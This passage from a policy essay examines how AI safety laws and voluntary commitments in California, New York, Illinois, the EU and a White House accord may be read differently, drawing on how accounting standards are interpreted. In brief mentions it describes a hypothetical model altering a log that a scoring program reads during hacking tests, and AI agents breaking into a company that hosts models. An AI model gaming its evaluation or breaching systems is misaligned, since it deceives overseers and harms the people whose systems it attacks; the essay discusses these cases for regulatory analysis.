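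A short delay is cheaper and probably more common. A developer can release a model in the United States in March and in Europe in May, and use the interval to finish the report the AI Office requires before a European release. The European authority then judges a model that has already had two months of public use. This could improve safety if problems appear in time for the developer to correct them, but it means American users try the model first.

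Withholding a model is much less practical within the United States. Several of the largest developers are based in California, and its law covers their internal use of models. Blocking users in Illinois or New York is technically possible, but a developer would lose a large market to avoid duties that mostly resemble California's.

### Writing a promise that every reader must accept

A developer that can't choose between strict and lenient readers can write a promise vague enough to leave them little to disagree about. In the earlier invented example, the officials in A, B and C could dispute what "We test every new model for dangerous capabilities before deployment" requires. If the developer instead wrote "We test models at appropriate points in their development", all three would read the same weak promise, and even the strictest official would have little to enforce.

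This takes almost no effort and works in every jurisdiction that judges a company by the company's own framework. An observer would also see no sign of disagreement, because several authorities would agree that the company had complied.

New York's requirement for detail somewhat limits the tactic, and a vague framework won't help a developer justify a model's risks to the AI Office. Customers and employees may object too. But a vague framework that covers every topic on SB 53's list may well satisfy that law. California's officials are therefore the most exposed to vague drafting, at least until a court decides how specific a framework must be.

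### Choosing the auditor

The audit that Illinois requires from 2028 may be the closest thing to forum-shopping in the AI laws. METR's summary mentions no public body that assigns the auditor. A developer can therefore engage in what accountants call opinion shopping, asking several firms how they would approach the audit and hiring the one whose interpretation it prefers.

Suppose a developer gives selected customers early access to a model before testing it. One audit firm regards early access as deployment and would report a material deviation from the framework, while another regards it as part of the evaluation. The second firm may charge no more than the first, and its conclusion will be public because the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials in other states can't treat that conclusion as binding, but the developer can cite it as evidence that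 its reading was reasonable.

The Illinois legislature anticipated part of the problem. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. Its report must describe its methods and explain any material deviation. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency get the redacted report and may ask for the full one.

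These rules are better at preventing bribery than at stopping a developer from choosing a sympathetic auditor. An auditor can be independent and competent and still sincerely believe the lenient reading, and a developer would most like to find such an auditor. Accounting firms face the same temptation, but they also answer to professional bodies and regulators, and have to follow agenda decisions on what a standard requires. AI auditors will have no comparable explanations to follow.

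### Following the strictest reading everywhere

Many developers will find it easier not to look for the most favourable reading. A company trains a model once and usually runs one set of tests for all markets. If Illinois requires those tests before the first outside customer gets access, the company has to run them by then, and a more lenient reading in California saves it almost nothing. Bradford makes this one of the conditions for the Brussels effect, in which a strict rule spreads when a company can't cheaply act differently in different markets.

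The state laws and the EU's Code mostly regulate activities of this kind, such as testing a model, protecting its weights and deciding when its risks are acceptable. They also share many of the same measures, as CSIS found, so a company that meets the strictest version has usually taken most of the measures in the others. A single standard also helps in court, because if a developer used a looser definition of "deployment" in one state, lawyers for the other states could use it as evidence against the developer.

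The incentive disappears when a company can separate its markets cheaply. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America were no longer under contract with its Irish company, which made the regulation harder to apply to them. Facebook already had the users' locations in its records, and changing the contract cost very little.

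AI developers can similarly vary what they add after training from one jurisdiction to another. A company could switch off a persuasive voice feature in Europe, where the Code covers harmful manipulation, and leave it on in the United States. It could send the AI Office a detailed report and give the American public a short one. It could report incidents to each authority at that authority's deadline, instead of reporting to all of them by the earliest one. One might therefore expect developers to follow the strictest reading for training and testing, and local readings for product features and paperwork.

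Weak enforcement also reduces the incentive to follow a strict reading. In practice, companies will follow the strictest reading that is expensive to ignore. A large developer wouldn't change its testing worldwide to avoid South Korea's maximum fine of roughly $20,000, however strictly Korean officials read the law.

The strategy fails altogether when obeying one authority means disobeying another. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive barring people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Under the EU's Code, outside evaluators should have adequate access to a model, which may include a version with very few safeguards. If a developer under such a directive wanted to sell the model in Europe and use a European evaluator, it could not satisfy both authorities by being more careful. It would have to find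 an American evaluator whom the AI Office accepted, persuade the US government to make an exception, or stay out of the European market.

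## Could one body, or a network, keep the readings together?

No existing body could interpret AI safety commitments for every authority, because AI mostly lacks the conditions that the body interpreting accounting standards depends on. A single interpreter for part of the field is more realistic. The European Commission already explains the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for 27 countries, and members of Congress have proposed giving a federal official a similar role in the United States. Authorities could also keep their separate powers and compare cases, as Europe's accounting regulators do.

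### What made one accounting interpreter possible

| Condition | In accounting | In AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of the text | The IASB writes and amends every Standard | Each legislature owns its law, and each developer its framework |
| Adoption by reference | Many countries' laws point to the IASB's text | New York and Illinois copied California's definitions into their own statutes |
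| People who need comparability | Investors compare companies across borders | Few people depend on comparing frameworks |
| Firms that carry readings abroad | Global audit networks | No equivalent yet |
| Regulators who follow the discussion | They observe the Committee's meetings | There is no committee to observe |

A country that adopts IFRS by reference writes the name of the Standards into its law and leaves the wording to the IASB. When the Committee explains that wording, it explains the law of every such country at once. By contrast, an explanation of California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only California's law, even though New York has the same words. (Accounting is messier in practice, since the EU endorses each Standard separately and some countries republish the Standards as their own.)

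Investors create a steady demand for consistent accounting because they can lose money if two companies mean different things by "profit". The IFRS Foundation says its interpretive work aims to protect "a single set of global Standards" for people who use accounts. That work involved 189 papers for 24 Committee meetings over five years. Campaigners and researchers compare AI safety frameworks, but they are unlikely to pay for a permanent staff to interpret them. Insurers might eventually want such a staff. An insurer that covered losses from a "critical safety incident" would need that phrase to mean the same thing in Chicago as in New York.

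AI has no established audit firms that could apply the same reading across jurisdictions, though several states are creating demand for them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that set up a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Utah legislators are also considering compulsory audits. At the event she covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said legislators first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Without a common standard, even a firm that worked in every state would have no common reading to apply.

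Securities regulators also hear the Committee's reasoning before they have to enforce the result, because their international organisation, IOSCO, sends an observer. No AI body brings the European AI Office and the three American attorneys general together in this way.

The lack of a single owner may matter less than the accounting example suggests. American states have kept the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales, secured loans and other business dealings, reasonably consistent for decades. The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute draft the code, each state enacts its own copy, and a joint editorial board publishes commentaries on disputed provisions. The commentaries aren't binding, but judges cite them. One of the code's stated purposes is uniformity among the states, which gives a judge in one state a reason to follow a judge in another. The three AI laws have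 no editorial board and no uniformity clause, though each legislature could add the clause in one sentence.

### Owning the text is not enough

The IFRS Foundation also has sustainability reporting standards. The board that writes them began work in 2022, but the standards still had no interpretations committee in March 2026. In the Foundation's *Due Process Handbook Proposed Revisions* (2024), the staff postponed several questions about the accounting committee, such as whether to give agenda decisions a clearer name, until the new board had considered how to support its own standards.

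In the Foundation's 2025 consultation, the respondents who raised the gap disagreed about how urgent it was. Some wanted a committee. A smaller group saw no immediate need for one but asked the trustees to keep the question under review, or to say whether they would create a committee and how it would work. One respondent worried about a single committee serving both sets of standards.

The IFRS Foundation's staff replied that a revision of the procedures was the wrong place to decide on a new committee, which would need its own consultation. But they recommended that the trustees soon begin discussing whether the sustainability board needs an additional body, as the trustees had acknowledged in 2021 it might. A temporary group already discusses questions about the first two sustainability standards, but the staff said the Foundation had not set it up in place of a committee.

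The IASB's predecessor waited much longer, as it started writing accounting standards in 1973 and had no interpretations committee until 1997. One good reason to wait is that an interpreter needs real questions, and a new text hasn't produced many. No court had ruled on the meaning of SB 53's main terms by December 2026. But officials and companies form habits while they wait, and habits can last a long time, as they did at the companies that kept their old national practices under IFRS.

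### The EU has an interpreter that can also punish

The EU's AI Office explains the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through guidelines and contacts with developers, but only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. A developer can challenge a fine in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. National courts can also ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act, for instance in a dispute between a developer and a company that built a product on its model. A ruling binds authorities in every member state, a power the IFRS Interpretations Committee has never had.

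It is less clear whether the Court of Justice could interpret the Code of Practice, which isn't legislation. In a 2016 case about an Irish building contract, the Court decided that it could interpret a technical standard written by a private body because EU law gave the standard legal effects. The Court might reason similarly about the Code because providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although the Code's legal effects are weaker.

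For the first few years, developers will mostly have to rely on the AI Office's reading. A developer that challenged the office in court could wait years for a ruling. WhatsApp's case against the European Data Protection Board was still undecided more than four years after the board's decision.

The AI Office's double role also makes it riskier for developers to ask it questions. A company can submit a question to the IFRS Interpretations Committee with little fear, because the Committee cannot investigate companies. A developer that asks the AI Office whether a recent breach was "serious" has told its regulator about the breach. Developers may therefore ask fewer candid questions, and the Office would learn less about where the Code is unclear.

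### Letting a federal rule count in the states

California and New York have prepared for a common rule on incident reports. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting requirements. The federal text must address catastrophic risk and set reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to California's, but it doesn't have to require that reports be sent to California.

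Once a developer opts to follow the federal text as a substitute, violating that text also violates California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies. New York's RAISE Act has a matching clause.

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report every loss of control within 48 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt, and both states designated the rule. A developer could then report once, under one definition. If people disagreed about what counted as a loss of control, the agency could explain or amend the rule. This would be much closer to IFRS than the present arrangement is, because one body would control the text and several would enforce it.

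The clauses cover incident reports but not safety frameworks, so they would not have helped with the dispute over OpenAI's promised safeguards. Each state also decides for itself whether a federal rule is "substantially equivalent". A rule requiring reports within ten days would be stricter than California's 15-day limit but much looser than New York's 72 hours, so it could well qualify only in California.

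By December 2026, there was no comparable federal reporting law to designate. The federal government examines new models before release under a voluntary scheme that the president ordered in June. But Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework for evaluating models that it had discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Federal officials may have developed a consistent reading of what makes a model safe enough to release, but regulators in California, the EU and the UK cannot follow it while the framework is unpublished.

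### Would preemption leave one reader?

Congress could instead displace the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Most of the attempts so far appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026):

- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
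- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14365. It creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes recommendations for legislation, which call for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose a three-year preemption of state laws in a draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
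- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) votes to consult on a policy statement. Under it, federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the largest models.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan publishes a summary of a revised version that would spare more protective state laws.

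None of this had displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by December 2026. The president can use an executive order to direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but not to cancel the state's law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued this about the order, and he and his organisation have made the same objection to the FTC's statement. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, but the state rewrote it in May before the courts ruled.

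Political pressure has sometimes stopped state bills without a ruling. A Utah bill used the same computing threshold as California's law and would have imposed its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. White House officials called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill did not pass the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

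As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would come closest to giving the country a single interpreter. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the organisations that check developers. Representative Scott Peters supported the bill for its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

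Federal courts could still disagree with the under secretary. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable. They do respect rulemaking power that Congress has clearly given an agency, so the under secretary's formal rules would carry more weight than informal explanations.

The bill would also change the definition of a critical safety incident. In Trahan's summary, the term includes loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the summary does not mention the death or injury that California requires in both cases. If the bill's full definition also leaves out that condition, developers would have to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach, and would not first need to decide whether the agents had been deceptive.

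The November revision would make the federal law a floor, which states could exceed but not fall below. It isn't obvious how to apply this. If the federal law gave developers seven days to report any serious cyberattack by a model, New York's 72-hour deadline would be more protective, but its definition of an incident would cover fewer attacks. A court could compare the deadlines and the definitions separately, or ask which law protects people better overall. The first method might combine New York's deadline with the federal definition, a combination neither legislature chose. A floor would therefore still leave several readers in place, and they could also disagree about what "more protective" means.

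Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan may advance the revised bill without Obernolte. They count at least 56 Democratic senators, short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto it. At the event Keith covered on 1 December, Butler didn't expect the president to sign a bill within a year. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the failed bill, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law in that time. He also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

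### The White House accord leaves interpretation to its signatories

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for overseeing it all.

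The accord names nobody to decide what these promises mean, so those who made them will interpret them. The companies are to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

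The wording makes this more important. Companies promise that their models will not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", and that outside assessors will check whether controls are "operating as intended". Both tests depend on what the company intended, which the company knows best. The accord also allows either an auditor or an evaluator, so one company could hire someone to check its paperwork, another could hire someone to attack its model, and they could both claim to have kept the same promise.

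The Associated Press reported that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. According to Crowell & Moring, the force will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It could comment on what the accord requires, but Crowell & Moring do not list interpreting it among the force's tasks.

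Government officials may have to interpret the accord anyway. The FTC can pursue companies that mislead consumers about their practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. An official who accused a signatory of misleading the public about its audits would have to decide what the accord means by an independent audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a public promise can have legal consequences even if the accord itself creates no legal duty.

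Letting competitors define their own duties also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to say little at a meeting about what a reasonable safeguard is, which is what the companies need to discuss to reach a common reading.

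### How Europe's accounting regulators compare cases

ESMA can't decide an individual company's case for a national accounting regulator, so it relies heavily on discussion. Regulators from across the European Economic Area meet several times a year at the European Enforcers Coordination Sessions. Under ESMA's guidelines, a regulator with a difficult case should discuss it with the others before deciding, if there is time. Afterwards, the regulator enters significant decisions in a confidential database. Regulators who later face similar facts should take those decisions into account, but each remains responsible for its own decisions.

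ESMA periodically publishes a selection of the decisions without naming the companies. Each entry describes the company's accounting, the regulator's decision and the reasons for it under the relevant Standard. These entries are not general interpretations of IFRS. If a discussion shows that the Standard is unclear, ESMA can refer the question to the Interpretations Committee, as it did with the Greek bond exchange in 2012.

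This arrangement needs no new law on what the Standards mean, and it gives a regulator a chance to hear the opposing view before committing itself. Its effect is hard to measure because the discussions are private. The sessions were already taking place in the summer of 2011 and did not stop banks from valuing Greek bonds in incompatible ways, but the banks had chosen their valuations before any regulator had a case to discuss.

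### Sharing AI incidents without exposing them

A similar exchange for AI would first need permission to share information. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It is unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" includes agencies in New York, and the list doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that adequately protects it. The Commission would have to decide whether it could make such an arrangement with a single American state.

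Removing the developer's name wouldn't protect it much. Europe has thousands of listed companies, so an anonymous entry about a manufacturer's leases reveals little. Only a few companies train frontier models, and anyone who read about agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models would think of OpenAI. A detailed account of the method could also help the next attacker. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines anonymised information about incidents. That protects developers better, but totals can't show how an official read a disputed phrase.

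Officials could share the question and leave out the case, as the IFRS Interpretations Committee does when it answers a question about described facts. For example:

*A developer tests how well a model can hack. The model alters a log that a scoring program reads. Nobody uses that log to supervise the model. Has the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's monitoring?*

Each authority could publish its answer and reasons, including any disagreement. No reader would need to know who the developer was or how the model altered the log. The same method would work for safety frameworks, for instance to ask whether early access for a dozen paying customers counts as deployment. The method's main weakness is that a short description may leave out the fact that decides the case.

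Attorneys general would probably be reluctant to take part. California's is suing OpenAI, and a defendant could quote his published answer against him in court. The offices that receive incident reports in the three states have less at stake, because they don't bring the large cases. They could start with the European AI Office and let the attorneys general observe, much as securities regulators observe the Committee.

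### What the institutes and the US–China talks can settle

In November 2024, nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to connect the government institutes that test AI models. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes what the network can do. Its members run joint tests and compare their methods.

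Common tests could settle some of the facts behind a dispute. An agreed test for long-range autonomy, for example, would have narrowed the argument between OpenAI and its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. They would still have disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, because a test can't settle how to interpret its wording.

The network also lacks some of the most important authorities. A federal centre represents the United States, so California, New York and Illinois have no seats of their own. Most of the other institutes can't enforce anything, though the EU's AI Office is the main exception. China, home to several Seoul signatories, was not a founding member.

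The United States and China discuss AI in separate bilateral talks. Their officials held a first formal meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune.

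Such a channel could help if a model developed in one country attacked systems in the other. Officials would need some shared idea of which events justify a call, and other authorities might use it too. But neither government can decide what SB 53 or the Code of Practice requires. The Seoul commitments are the only text in this group that companies in both countries have signed. Even for those commitments, the two governments could at most agree on what they expect from their own companies.

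### Should there be one central body?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on the history of other international organisations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body can have more political power and waste less effort, partly because governments with few experts can follow one forum more easily than ten. But it can also be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules may discourage countries from joining. They saw some benefit in forum-shopping, since it can let countries get round a forum that is not working. They thought the design matters a great deal, and that a poorly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

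They wrote about governing AI in general, and an interpreter needs fewer powers than a body that writes and enforces rules. Governments could join more easily if they remained free to reject the interpreter's answers. But the benefits would be smaller too. Developers can rarely choose their authority, so reducing forum-shopping would achieve little. An interpreter also couldn't stop a developer from writing a vague promise.

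The best argument for an interpreter is that a company would know what a promise requires before it acts. Industry groups say inconsistency is very costly. Schruers's association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in working out what three states' different readings of one definition would cost.

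Slowness is a serious objection when the question is about an incident, but less so when it is about wording. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident can't wait the roughly four months that the IFRS decision on cloud software took. It could wait that long to learn what "deployment" means, because the answer would also apply to every later model.

Industry capture would be harder to avoid than in accounting. Most of the Committee's decisions have small effects on many companies, but a decision about frontier models would greatly affect perhaps a dozen. Those companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology. A body interpreting AI commitments could hold public meetings and require its members to serve independently, as the Committee does, but it would still have fewer independent experts to choose from.

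The most difficult objection to a single interpreter is that every state would share its errors. Suppose "materially increased catastrophic risk" has only two possible readings, and each of the three states independently has a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong one. All three would agree about 52 per cent of the time, and all three would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If they followed one interpreter with the same chance of error, they would always agree, but all three would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because a specialist body should make fewer mistakes and state officials would probably influence one another. In this example, though, even following an interpreter that was wrong only 5 per cent of the time would make all three states wrong together more often than reading the phrase separately.

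A shared mistake also does more harm in AI safety than in accounting. Investors can at least compare companies that all measure an asset in the same mistaken way, but if every authority adopts a reading that is too lenient, dangerous incidents may go unreported everywhere. When authorities interpret a commitment separately, one strict authority may be enough to bring an incident to light, as when OpenAI reported to Brussels an event that California's law did not cover. A central interpreter would therefore be safer if authorities could adopt stricter readings than its own, although developers would then have less certainty.

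In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't prescribe policy, so it could inform whoever interprets the commitment but not replace them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes something stronger. An international organisation would set minimum standards for countries' oversight of AI and certify the countries, rather than individual companies, that met them. Member countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could withhold specialised chips from them. The paper compares this with how international bodies check countries' supervision of aviation and shipping. Unlike the IFRS Interpretations Committee, such an organisation could act on differences in enforcement, by refusing to certify a country that had the right law but never applied it.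 It would have trouble with the United States, where the relevant laws belong to individual states, because it would have to decide whether strict oversight in California was enough to certify the whole country.
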